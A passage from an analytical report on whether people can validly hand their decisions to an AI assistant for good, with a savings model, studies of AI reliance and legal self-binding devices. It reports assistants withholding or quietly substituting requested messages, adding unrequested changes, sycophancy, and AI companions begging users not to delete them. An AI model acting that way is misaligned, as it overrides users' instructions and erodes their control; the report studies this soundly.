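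Neither permanence nor ignorance alone makes consent invalid. Ana's consent to D is in doubt because D combines several features: someone else will choose acts she cannot foresee, she will be unable to stop them, and they may affect her health, home and family. The more of these features an arrangement has, the less her original signature can justify what happens later.

The strength of the objection to version C therefore depends heavily on its terms. If Ana permanently instructed the assistant to put a tenth of her pay into a pension until she turned sixty-five, she might regret it in a year when she needed the money, but she would have agreed to one rule that she could understand in advance. If the assistant could do whatever it thought best with everything she owned, the objection would be almost as strong as it is against version D. Version B limits the number of unknown decisions by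 lasting only a year, but the assistant could still sell her house in that time.

### A numerical model of version C

Even if Ana's consent to C is valid, C could still be a bad deal for her. A small model, devised for this report and using invented numbers, can show what Ana loses through the lock and when the lock might be worth having.

Each year Ana manages her own money is worth *s* = 10 points to her. A year with a good delegate is worth *g* = 12, and a year with a bad one is worth *b* = 4. The delegate is good with probability *p* = 0.9, but Ana can't tell which kind she has until after the first year. The arrangement runs for *T* = 20 years, which stands for the rest of her life.

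If she is free to leave, she dismisses a bad delegate after year one and gains *s* − *b*, or 6 points, in each of the 19 years that remain. There is a 10 percent chance that she will need to do this. The right to revoke is therefore worth:

(1 − *p*)(*s* − *b*)(*T* − 1) = 0.1 × 6 × 19 = 11.4 points

But Ana might also use that right badly. Suppose there is a probability *r* that she dismisses a good delegate after the first year, perhaps because it refused to pay for a motorcycle. She would then lose *g* − *s*, or 2 points, in each remaining year. The expected cost of this mistake, which a lock would prevent, is:

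*p* × *r* × (*g* − *s*)(*T* − 1) = 0.9 × *r* × 2 × 19 = 34.2*r* points

The lock is worthwhile only if 34.2*r* is greater than 11.4, so *r*, the chance Ana expects of dismissing a good delegate, must be greater than one third.

| Arrangement | Expected points over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Ana manages her own money | 200 |
| Delegate, locked in from the first day | 224 |
| Delegate, revocable, and Ana never dismisses a good one | 235.4 |
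| Delegate, revocable, and Ana dismisses a good one a third of the time | 224 |
| Delegate, revocable, and Ana always dismisses a good one | 201.2 |

A company could truthfully tell Ana that she would average 224 points by signing up for C, compared with 200 by managing alone. But it would be leaving out a better option, which is to use the same delegate and keep the right to dismiss it.

The length of the arrangement does not affect the one-third threshold, because a longer lock increases the benefit and the harm in the same proportion. The quality of the delegate has a large effect. If *p* rises to 0.99, the lock is worthwhile once *r* exceeds about 3 percent, so better technology strengthens the case for C. If *p* is 0.75 or lower, the lock is never worthwhile. The threshold also rises if the bad delegate is worse, and when *b* is 0, *r* has to exceed 56 percent.

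The model leaves out several things that would make the right to revoke more valuable. Ana could replace a bad delegate with a better one, and if she dismissed a good one in anger, she could take it back the next week. A good delegate might also turn bad after an update or a change of owner. If there were a one-in-ten chance of this after year ten, and Ana needed another year to notice, the right to revoke would be worth about 16.3 points.

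Other omitted factors favor the lock. Ana might manage her money less well after years without practice, so she would gain less by leaving. The assistant might also talk her out of leaving. If a bad assistant succeeded half the time, the right to revoke would be worth only 5.7 points, and the lock would be the better choice once *r* exceeded one sixth. But that would be an odd reason to sign, since the assistant's own manipulation would have made the exit less useful.

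The model also scores every year by the same standards. If Ana comes to care more about seeing her sister than about her savings, a delegate that scored 12 by her old standards may score 7 by her new ones. The points leave out any value in making decisions herself and any harm in living at the assistant's mercy.

### Waiting before a lock, and locking only part

Ana could also try the assistant first and sign the lock later. Economists call what she would gain "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is something to learn by waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied cases such as wild land that development would destroy for good. If people may later learn how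 valuable the land is, they have an extra reason to preserve it for now.

All three conditions hold in the model. If Ana tried the delegate for a year with the right to leave, then locked it in only if it was good, she would expect 235.4 points, 11.4 more than if she signed on the first day. The lock would also keep her from dismissing a good delegate later. The best plan in the model is therefore a trial year followed by a permanent lock. This result is more favorable to C than the comparison in the table.

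That plan works only if Ana learns everything she needs to know in the first year. If the company can replace the model in year six and her own wishes can change in year nine, she has a similar reason to wait at the end of every year. Waiting is worthwhile until the danger of a rash dismissal outweighs what she expects to learn. That point may come quickly for some narrow tasks, such as paying into a pension, but it is hard to see how it could come for decisions about everything she owns.

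A binding commitment also does not have to cover every decision. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) analyzes a person who wants to protect her savings from temptation but may also have a good reason to spend. In advance, she values spending an amount *c* now and keeping *k* for later at θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*). *U* and *W* measure how much good the money does her now and later, and θ is higher when she needs it more now, such as when her boiler breaks. When she actually decides how much to spend, she uses θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*) instead. If β is 0.7, she gives the future only 70 percent of the weight she gave it in advance.

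Without temptation (β = 1), she should keep every choice open. If θ never varied, she would learn nothing new and should fix the amounts in advance. When she faces both temptation and uncertainty, Amador and colleagues find that the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings. Under certain conditions on how her needs vary, that minimum is the only restriction she needs. It works because it blocks spending so high that her earlier self would not approve of it in any emergency, so she loses no useful flexibility.

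The best plan sometimes also has a costly exit. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov correct two of the original results and show that the best plan can include "money burning", meaning options that deliberately waste some of the person's money. One example is a savings account with a penalty for early withdrawal. The penalty discourages her from withdrawing money on a whim, but she can still get it if she needs it badly enough.

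These results favor an arrangement much milder than version C. Ana would set a minimum for her savings, perhaps with a large financial penalty for going below it, and keep control of the rest of her money. But the mathematics does not determine who should set the minimum. Amador and colleagues apply the same analysis to a paternalist who cares about someone but disagrees with her preferences, and suggest it may help in thinking about minimum schooling laws.

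The model's assumption that only the person herself knows how much she needs the money may also become less realistic as AI improves. If an outsider could observe and verify her need, a contract could set the right amount for each situation, and she would have no reason to keep the choice open. An assistant that read Ana's messages and knew the state of her boiler might come close to doing this, which would strengthen the case for letting it control her spending. Its knowledge would not help with choices such as the loan to her brother, where she still has to decide what matters to her.

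## How people come to depend on AI decisions

Version A lets Ana stop her assistant at any time, but she could still lose the ability or the will to stop it. Researchers have studied parts of this process, such as how often people ask AI to decide for them, whether they act on the answer and what happens when they change their minds. No study described here observed a permanent delegation or followed anyone from a first request for advice to being unable to run their life alone, so it is an inference that these parts together produce a delegation that is permanent in practice.

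### How often people ask Claude to decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values.

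The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The kind closest to delegation is "action distortion potential", which arises when a user largely leaves value-laden actions to the AI, for example by having it write a breakup message. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for distorted action | What the user does | Share of conversations |
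|---|---|---|
| Mild | Asks for direction on minor decisions but keeps authority | About 1 in 47 |
| Moderate | Regularly hands over some significant decisions | About 1 in 113 |
| Severe | Hands over many decisions in different areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

Roughly 250 of the 1.5 million conversations were severe cases, and moderate cases were more than fifty times as common. The severe cases come closest to version A, although the users still had to carry out most of what Claude decided. Sharma and colleagues illustrate scale with a figure of 100 million chatbot conversations a day, which at the same rate would include about 17,000 severe cases.

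Some users had Claude write their romantic messages, choose the emojis and decide how many hours to wait before replying, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. They appeared to send the messages almost unchanged and then came back for the next one. Others consulted Claude before nearly everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages. Severe reliance of this kind appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations.

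In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user had lost or rejected their other sources of support. Ana could ask a friend to help her relearn how to budget, but some of the people who depend most on an assistant may have nobody to ask.

Two Claude models sorted the conversations so that the researchers could study them without reading them. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This test is lenient because the scale has only four levels, and ratings of "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement. The filter also wrongly removed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The figure of 1 in 6,000 is therefore a rough estimate.

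Anthropic emphasizes that Claude usually did not steer people. Users asked what to do or what to write, and most accepted the answer with little resistance. The company attributes the loss of agency to "people voluntarily ceding it, and Claude obliging rather than redirecting". But "voluntarily" here means only that users asked, which does not show that they were informed or competent to consent. Users in distress were more likely to hand over their judgment, and about 1 in 300 conversations contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

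Users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's words or moral judgments in ways that did not fit their own values. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then written that it did not sound like them.

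The researchers often identified these cases by an expression of regret, so low ratings were to be expected. They also compared different conversations instead of asking the same people twice, so the ratings are weak evidence that people enjoy handing over a decision and regret it later. Users who had acted on false beliefs still gave high ratings, which suggests that some people never notice a problem and would have little use for a right to revoke.

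Among more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. People may have started to trust Claude with more personal matters, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it could miss someone gradually handing over their decisions. A person who asked about a job on Monday and a divorce on Tuesday could appear as two people with one question each. On the other hand, many people who asked Claude what to do may have done something else.

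The study by Sharma and colleagues is also of limited use for Ana's case because it measures whether a person's beliefs, judgments and actions go wrong, not whether she still has the authority to decide. They do not treat deference or lost skill as disempowering in itself. Under their definition, for example, someone who has GPS is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. If Ana's assistant always acted on her values and kept her well informed, even version D, in which she can never take her authority back, might not count as disempowering.

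### Do people follow the advice?

In a later sample of 1 million conversations, Anthropic found that people sought personal guidance in about 6 percent. Asking would create little dependence if people usually ignored the answer.

Controlled trials suggest that people often follow advice from AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most had a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who discussed personal issues reported following its advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group.

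Most people also followed suggestions about hobbies, so the difference of 16 percentage points is a more useful guide to the effect of a serious conversation than the 75.6 percent alone. More than 60 percent followed advice that the researchers' software classed as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming to act on. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have done what they already planned to do.

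Participants' wellbeing fell temporarily after the personal conversations, and the researchers found no lasting difference from the control group. The study used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how good a current assistant's decisions would be. But it shows that many people will follow an AI system's advice without any measurable gain in wellbeing. Ana may have better reason to trust her assistant than the participants had, but her willingness to follow its advice is not evidence that it is helping her.

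Repeated use may also make people more willing to follow advice. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user based on a survey, and the third's had no personal information. Willingness to take the chatbot's advice rose in all three groups, though only by about 0.08 standard deviations per session.

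By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. The group without personalization and the group whose chatbot had a memory had become less comfortable asking other people, but the group with survey profiles had not. If this continued for years, Ana might have fewer people to turn to when she wanted to leave.

But the study lasted only five days, and every group used a chatbot. No group discussed the same problems with a person or wrote about them in a diary, so the study cannot establish that AI caused the changes over time. Several feared effects of personalization also did not appear. Participants with a personalized chatbot felt no closer to it than the others felt to theirs, had no less confidence in their own abilities and accepted no more impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance. At first, they were less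 willing than the others to take their chatbot's advice.

In a month-long trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that AI designed to seek a relationship with the user had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. It made people feel slightly better in the moment, but this benefit faded with repeated use. A person could keep returning to such a system without becoming happier or unhappier, and so have no obvious reason to reconsider using it.

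### Do assistants hand decisions back?

An assistant could slow this process by returning important decisions to the user. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on this and five other behaviors they think support human agency. Each behavior's test consists of 500 separate messages from simulated users.

In the "Defer Important Decisions" test, the user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. In early trials the models consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers made the test harder by adding reasons to let the model decide, such as the user's stress. Ana, who finds choosing exhausting, would give much the same reason.

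Each response started with ten points and lost some for each fault. The average score was 39.2 percent of the available points. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. Scores also varied widely within companies. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8 percent, while its GPT-4.1-Mini scored 2.1. A typical response expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

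OpenAI's o3 was also the judge, so it graded its own responses. This probably did not distort the results much, because three other models repeated most of the grading and ranked the tested models similarly. The researchers also asked 468 people to assess 900 responses from across the benchmark. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. This suggests there is little consensus about what supporting someone's agency means.

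A low score on the benchmark is not necessarily a fault, because Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people should not rely on today's models for consequential decisions in one brief exchange. A user who has already thought hard about a job offer may want a straight answer, and she is free to reject a recommendation. The models also answered each message separately, so the benchmark does not cover an assistant that makes decisions for years, or how it treats a user who tells it to ignore her and later changes her mind.

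The 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, and a company can change this behavior with an update. Another test in the benchmark checks whether a model declines roles such as the user's partner or financial adviser. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 percent on it, but the Claude 4 models that replaced them scored between 12 and 24 percent. If Ana chose an assistant because it kept returning the big decisions to her, its successor might not return them.

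Current training methods may do little to correct this. Companies often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which responses people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts, such as requests for a moral verdict, that were written to invite disempowering responses. Choosing the responses the model rated highest did not reduce the share that were disempowering, though it did not raise it much either. Training with such a model would therefore do little to teach an assistant to hand decisions back to users.

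Flattery can also keep users from questioning their reliance on an AI. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's research on personal guidance, which found sycophancy, meaning excessive praise or agreement, in 9 percent of conversations. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. If Ana asked such an assistant whether she was right to let it run her life, its agreement would be poor evidence that she was.

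### Losing the ability to supervise

To check her assistant's work, Ana has to be able to understand it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They apply what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when something goes wrong.

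Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways people can come to depend on agents. An agent produces more plans, messages and actions than a person can follow. A user who has to approve one request after another stops reading them closely. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passed its tests. People who use an agent from the start may never learn the task at all, so if Ana were twenty, she might have no old skills to recover.

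The approval step that Muse and Dots require before every purchase would be weaker if a user stopped looking at what she was buying. The record would still show that she had agreed.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. Much of that research concerns work, as do the studies of financial professionals and students that Buijsman and colleagues reviewed. These studies did not measure what happens when people stop managing their own money or appointments, though it is reasonable to expect similar effects. Some of the evidence is also indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, but these findings do not establish that those people could no longer write an essay unaided.

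A lost skill matters more if Ana needs it to regain control. Forgetting how to compare electricity tariffs would matter little, since a friend or a rival company's assistant could do it for her. Losing the ability to tell whether her savings were safe would be worse, because she might not know that she needed help. Switching to a rival assistant would end her dependence on the first one but not on AI.

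### When a user changes direction

Suppose Ana keeps her skills and, after ten years, wants to do something her assistant has learned not to expect of her. The assistant might let its accumulated picture of her override her current instruction without her permission, a problem that *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) calls "relational schema lock-in".

To test for it, Yang had six models hold a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive about a senior employee, Alex, whom the executive had removed. The executive then asked for a message that went against the direction of the conversation. After defending Alex's removal, for example, the executive would ask for an email offering Alex the job back. The executive did not ask for advice or explain the change.

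The models produced the message in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 produced it in all 45 of its runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first and produced it in only 4 of 45. When five of the models received the same requests without any earlier conversation, they wrote every message. The resistance therefore came from the earlier conversation, not from a general objection to the request.

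Of the 197 messages delivered, 71 contained changes that nobody had asked for, mostly apologies or conciliatory language. In another scenario, a company founder decided during the conversation not to take the company public and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses provided that email, while 45 withheld it and 36 announced something else, such as a pause in the plans.

Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people to see what users would do in this position. Each managed a fictional $10,000 investment, worked with an assistant on a letter supporting it, and later told the assistant to write a letter cancelling it. Yang scripted all of the assistant's responses and assigned participants at random to one of six versions.

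| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent the assistant's substitute | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter as asked | 88.3% | – | 11.7% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the user's earlier reasons | 46.8% | – | 53.2% |
| Questioned the decision without citing them | 55.0% | – | 45.0% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view | 60.7% | – | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted | 59.6% | – | 40.4% |
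| Wrote a letter suspending the investment | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

The substitute letter kept the investment pending. Of the 60 people who received it, 45 sent it, and 11 of those later said they still wanted to cancel. Recipients were no more likely than people whose assistant had obeyed to report that the assistant questioned their decision or tried to change their minds. Open resistance stopped more people from acting, but they could at least see the resistance, and every letter they sent carried out the cancellation.

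The other 34 people who sent the substitute said afterward that they wanted a suspension. The assistant may have changed their minds, or they may have adjusted their stated wishes to fit what they had just sent. Even in the group whose assistant obeyed, 43.3 percent preferred a suspension afterward, so many participants were not firmly committed to cancelling. No real money was at stake, and participants could request changes but not edit the letter themselves. The experiment shows how a substitution can affect a user's decision, but it did not measure how often real assistants make substitutions.

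For Ana, this means that a working stop button may not be enough. Under version A, she could tell the assistant to close an account or accept a job, and it might ask her to reconsider or do something slightly different in her name. She would keep her authority on paper but would have to check whether each instruction took effect. Yang did not test an instruction to dismiss the assistant altogether. (Agents that go beyond their instructions in other ways raise a separate problem of control.)

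Sometimes a user wants an assistant to hold her to an earlier decision. One of the 118 public reports that Yang collected came from a programmer who had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because the programmer wanted to learn. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. Yang does not count this as lock-in, since the user had authorized it. Ana's clause telling the assistant to ignore her would be a much larger authorization of the same kind. But unlike the programmer, Ana might hate the refusal, and her clause would still apply.

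Other reports describe AI companions that resisted being deleted. One user planned to delete their companions but gave up after the companions cried and begged. The user had a working delete button and presumably knew how to use it, but no longer had the will to go through with the deletion.

Still, some people do stop using AI systems. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to AI characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots altogether. The true share could be higher or lower, since nearly two-thirds of the original group did not respond. Giving up a companion is also easier in one respect than giving up an assistant that has run a household for a decade, because nobody has to take over tasks such as paying the bills.

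## Binding oneself in law, medicine and money

Some people want to bind themselves, unlike a user who finds, without having intended it, that she can no longer bring herself to leave an assistant. A gambler may expect to break his resolution to stop within a week, and a woman with early dementia may want her plans followed after her judgment fails. Law, medicine and finance already let such people restrict their later choices, and a ban on permanent delegation would have to coexist with these arrangements.

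| Device | Who holds the authority | How long it lasts | Who may end it | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable power of attorney | An agent the person chose | Usually until death | The person while competent, later a court | Court-imposed guardianship, and theft by the agent |
| Power coupled with an interest | Usually a lender or insurer | Until the holder's stake ends | The holder, or the borrower by repaying | A borrower who takes the money and cancels the security |
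| Personal service contract | The employer | The agreed term | The worker, who may owe damages | Forced labor, which is why courts will not order the work |
| Psychiatric advance directive | Doctors, within written instructions | A limited period in each crisis | The person, once she has capacity again | Refusing care in a crisis that she wanted when well |
| Gambling self-exclusion | Nobody, but operators must turn the gambler away | Six months to five years in Britain, or longer with renewal | Nobody during the term | Relapse, and operators who profit from it |

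### Powers of attorney

A "durable" power of attorney continues after the person who granted it loses mental capacity. NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law that state-appointed lawyers drafted for US states to adopt, makes every power durable unless the document says otherwise. The drafters assumed that most people would rather choose an agent than risk needing a guardian. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) closely follows the model's rules on how a power ends.

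The power of attorney does not lapse over time, so one signed at forty can still operate at ninety. The principal can revoke it while she has capacity, but if a bank honors the old document in good faith, without knowing she has revoked it, the transaction still binds her. The drafters' comments imply that she loses the right to revoke when she loses capacity. From then on, a court can limit, suspend or end the agent's authority.

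A durable power of attorney can therefore put a person's property beyond her control for the rest of her life. It is the closest ordinary legal equivalent to version C, in which Ana permanently hands over her money. But the person loses control only when she can no longer manage her affairs, whereas version C would override Ana while she was fully capable of managing hers.

The model act also provides for a principal who may be unable to watch the agent. The document cannot remove some of the agent's duties, and the agent remains liable for dishonesty or reckless indifference to the principal's interests. The agent needs her express permission to use powers that could drain her property, such as making gifts. The act lists people who may ask a court to review the agent's conduct. Ana could watch her assistant under version C, but without a similar outside check she could do nothing about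 what she saw.

Two definitions matter for AI. An agent must be a "person", which includes companies but not software, so Ana could not appoint the assistant itself, though she might be able to appoint the company behind it. Ohio's House Bill 469, which would deny AI systems legal personhood, would not change this. A person with an impairment counts as incapacitated only if she can't manage her property "even with the use of technological assistance". This wording dates from 2006 and was presumably written with simpler tools in mind, but read literally, it could mean that someone who can still decide with an AI assistant's explanations keeps her legal capacity, and therefore the right to dismiss the assistant.

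### Powers that the giver cannot revoke

Some powers are irrevocable from the start. For example, a borrower may pledge shares as security for a loan and authorize the lender to sell them if he doesn't repay. If he could cancel that authority after receiving the money, the security would be worthless. Lawyers call this a power coupled with an interest, because the holder has a stake in the property. An insurer's power to settle a claim against its customer is another example. NCCUSL leaves such powers out of its model act, since nobody expects the lender to act as the borrower's loyal representative.

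These powers exist to protect the holder, and they last only as long as the holder's stake. Ana's assistant has no stake in her savings, and the company's subscription fee would not create one, because being owed payment for the work doesn't give the company an interest in the property. If the company lent her money against her savings, it could keep a power to sell them until she repaid, but that power would not extend to her career or her medical treatment.

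Version D, the permanent handover of every decision, does not fit the standard American definition of agency. An agent acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control", but Ana would have no control under D. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses this definition to analyze AI systems that act for users.

An irrevocable trust might suit version C better. Ana would transfer her savings to a trustee, who would manage them for her benefit and could refuse to return them if she asked. But a trust can hold only property she already has, so it would not cover her wages over the next twenty years. Under the traditional American rule, a competent person who set up a trust for herself alone can also force it to end. If Ana's children were beneficiaries too, she would generally need their agreement, so their claim on the property, like the lender's, would make the arrangement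 harder to undo.

### Promises to work

The opera singer Johanna Wagner agreed to sing for three months at Benjamin Lumley's theatre in London and nowhere else. A rival then offered her more money. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English court forbade her to sing for the rival but said it had no power to make her sing for Lumley.

English and American courts still generally refuse to order people to perform personal services. A worker who quits early may owe damages, and a court may stop her from working for a competitor. But forcing her to work looks too much like servitude, and a judge would find it hard to tell whether an unwilling worker was doing her best. California goes further and, with some exceptions, does not let employers enforce such contracts beyond seven years.

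By analogy, if Ana promised to obey her assistant for life, she should still be able to leave, owing the company at most what it loses when one subscriber cancels. A huge cancellation fee could in effect prevent her from leaving, but courts commonly refuse to enforce fees that punish a customer instead of compensating the company.

Wagner's case also shows that a court may enforce a promise to avoid a particular act even when it will not enforce a promise to act under someone else's direction. A gambler who bars himself from casinos makes the first kind of promise, while Ana, under version D, would make a much broader version of the second.

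### Agreeing in advance to unwanted treatment

A person with bipolar disorder may know from experience that she refuses treatment during a manic episode and is later sorry that nobody insisted. She can use a psychiatric advance directive to set out, while she is well, how doctors should treat her in a crisis. Some patients also instruct doctors to treat them even if they object at the time. People call these instructions Ulysses clauses, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while they sailed past the Sirens.

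Washington State lets people choose whether they can revoke a directive while they lack capacity. People who give up that right can also consent in advance to up to 14 days in a psychiatric hospital. If they later resist, the hospital may still admit them if the law's conditions are met. They can revoke the directive once they regain capacity. The Netherlands has a similar arrangement, which requires a judge's authorization.

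A psychiatric directive comes closer than any other device to Ana's instruction to ignore her later objections, but it applies to treatment the patient has described, during an illness she has probably had before. Version D would let the assistant overrule Ana on a decision she had never considered, even when she was thinking as clearly as on the day she signed.

Even this limited arrangement can go wrong if doctors treat disagreement as a symptom. A patient may refuse a drug because it made her ill last time, and a doctor who wants to give it to her could too easily conclude that she lacks capacity. An assistant that judged its own user's capacity would have a similar conflict of interest, because finding that the user lacked capacity would leave it in charge.

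### Gambling bans

GAMSTOP, Britain's self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, is one of the strictest forms of self-binding in ordinary use. People can bar themselves for six months, one year or five years, and its terms don't let them end the ban early. All online gambling businesses with a British license have had to take part since March 2020. When the chosen term ends, the ban continues for up to seven more years unless the gambler asks the service to remove it and waits at least 24 hours.

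According to GAMSTOP's *Can I self exclude for more than five years*, users have also been able to choose a five-year ban that renews automatically since December 2024. The ban can renew four times, and users can turn off renewal only in the last six months of each period. Someone who never turned it off would be banned for 25 years.

The ban blocks the gambler only from licensed online gambling, however long it lasts. He can still spend his money on anything else, and nobody gains authority to run his life.

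*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) reviewed 55 studies. Several reported benefits from self-exclusion, but people often broke their bans. In one program covering many venues, about a third gambled at a place they had barred themselves from. In a study of online poker players, more than two-thirds went back to gambling after their first exclusion.

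Very short gambling bans appear to have little effect. In a randomized trial that Riley and colleagues describe, a seven-day ban reduced cravings but did not change short-term gambling habits. Heavy poker players who chose bans of under three months spent no less afterward than similar players who had not banned themselves. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System*, a Swiss survey, suggests that a ban must last at least six months to reduce problem gambling.

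Gamblers interviewed in Germany for *‘We are not the ones to blame’* thought a lifelong ban that was very hard to lift would discourage people from signing up. Yet one of them, Carl, said a year would be too short for him and wanted an unlimited ban, perhaps with some way to reverse it in the future.

Bans may also work without the gambler's consent. *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* cites early results in which people barred by others cut back their gambling about as much as people who had barred themselves. If that holds up, the success of self-exclusion is a weak argument for letting people bind themselves, because it could equally support binding them against their will. The case for leaving the choice to gamblers has to rest on respect for their authority over their own lives.

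### Experiments with locked savings and deposits

Economists have tested whether people want limits on access to their own savings and whether they benefit from them. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a Philippine bank that offered 710 current and former clients a new savings account. Savers could not withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Although the account paid only ordinary interest, 202 people (28 percent) opened one.

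After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among the people offered the account than in a control group. The estimate is imprecise, and the average gain was not clearly larger than in a third group that received only a visit encouraging them to save. Half of the people who opened an account never made another deposit.

Within the year, 110 accounts reached their unlock date, and savers left the money in 109 of them, which suggests that few resented the lock. But about half of all the accounts held only the opening deposit, worth about $2, so many savers had little at stake.

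A lock can also protect people from someone else's demands. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent more on sewing machines, kitchen appliances and similar goods after the bank offered them a locked account of their own. A woman whose brother keeps asking for money might want her assistant to refuse him for the same reason.

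*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a contract offered to smokers. Those who signed paid money into a bank account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed, and the bank gave it to charity if they failed. Only 11 percent signed, and by the end they had deposited an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income.

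Smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely than a control group to pass the test at six months. The effect was at least as large in a surprise test at twelve months, when no money depended on the result. But 66 percent of those who signed up failed to quit. J-PAL, a research center that runs and summarizes such trials, notes that weekly visits from deposit collectors may explain some of the benefit.

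In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) found a similar problem with savings. Customers of another Philippine bank could commit to regular deposits and set their own penalty for falling behind. About 27 percent of the people offered this account took it. On average, those offered it saved 429 pesos (about $10) more than a control group. But 55 percent of the account holders defaulted and paid the penalty, roughly a day's wages.

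John suspects that the customers who stopped chose penalties too small to overcome their lack of self-control. Bad luck does not explain this pattern well, because random emergencies would probably have interrupted people at many different points, whereas most customers either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. People who seemed more aware of their lack of self-control were less likely to sign up, and they set higher penalties when they did.

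John also compared other studies and found that often fewer than half of the people who adopt such commitments follow through. In *Do You Know Your Future Self?*, Branch and Mosenkis discuss remedies such as requiring stiffer penalties and turning away customers who seem likely to fail. They point out that turning people away would be paternalistic and would require confidence that the provider knows customers better than they know themselves.

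These experiments undermine the idea that anyone who asks for a lock knows she needs it. They do not show that her later judgment is better, since a saver who misses a deposit may still wish she had made it. But John's customers lost a day's wages and were then free of the contract, whereas Ana could not get out of version D if she had misjudged herself in choosing it.

### A user with early dementia

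Ruth is seventy-two and has early Alzheimer's disease. Her AI assistant already pays her bills and arranges her appointments, and she wants it to keep deciding for her when she no longer can. She understands what she is asking for. If a rule guaranteed that the assistant would always obey when she told it to stop, one confused instruction could cancel her rent payments and home care.

An arrangement modeled on the durable power of attorney could accommodate Ruth. She could revoke it while she had capacity, and someone else could end it after that. She might appoint her niece as agent and ask the niece to keep using the assistant. If the company doubled its price or the assistant started refusing sensible purchases, the niece could replace the assistant. Ruth would need a separate document for medical decisions, because the model act does not cover them.

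The plan is harder to arrange if Ruth has no niece. She could appoint the company, but it would then need an independent supervisor with the power to dismiss it. If she wants the power to start only when she loses capacity, the model act lets her choose anyone, including the agent, to certify that she has lost it. A company with both roles could declare her unfit to dismiss it. If she names nobody, a doctor or psychologist decides, which would be safer here.

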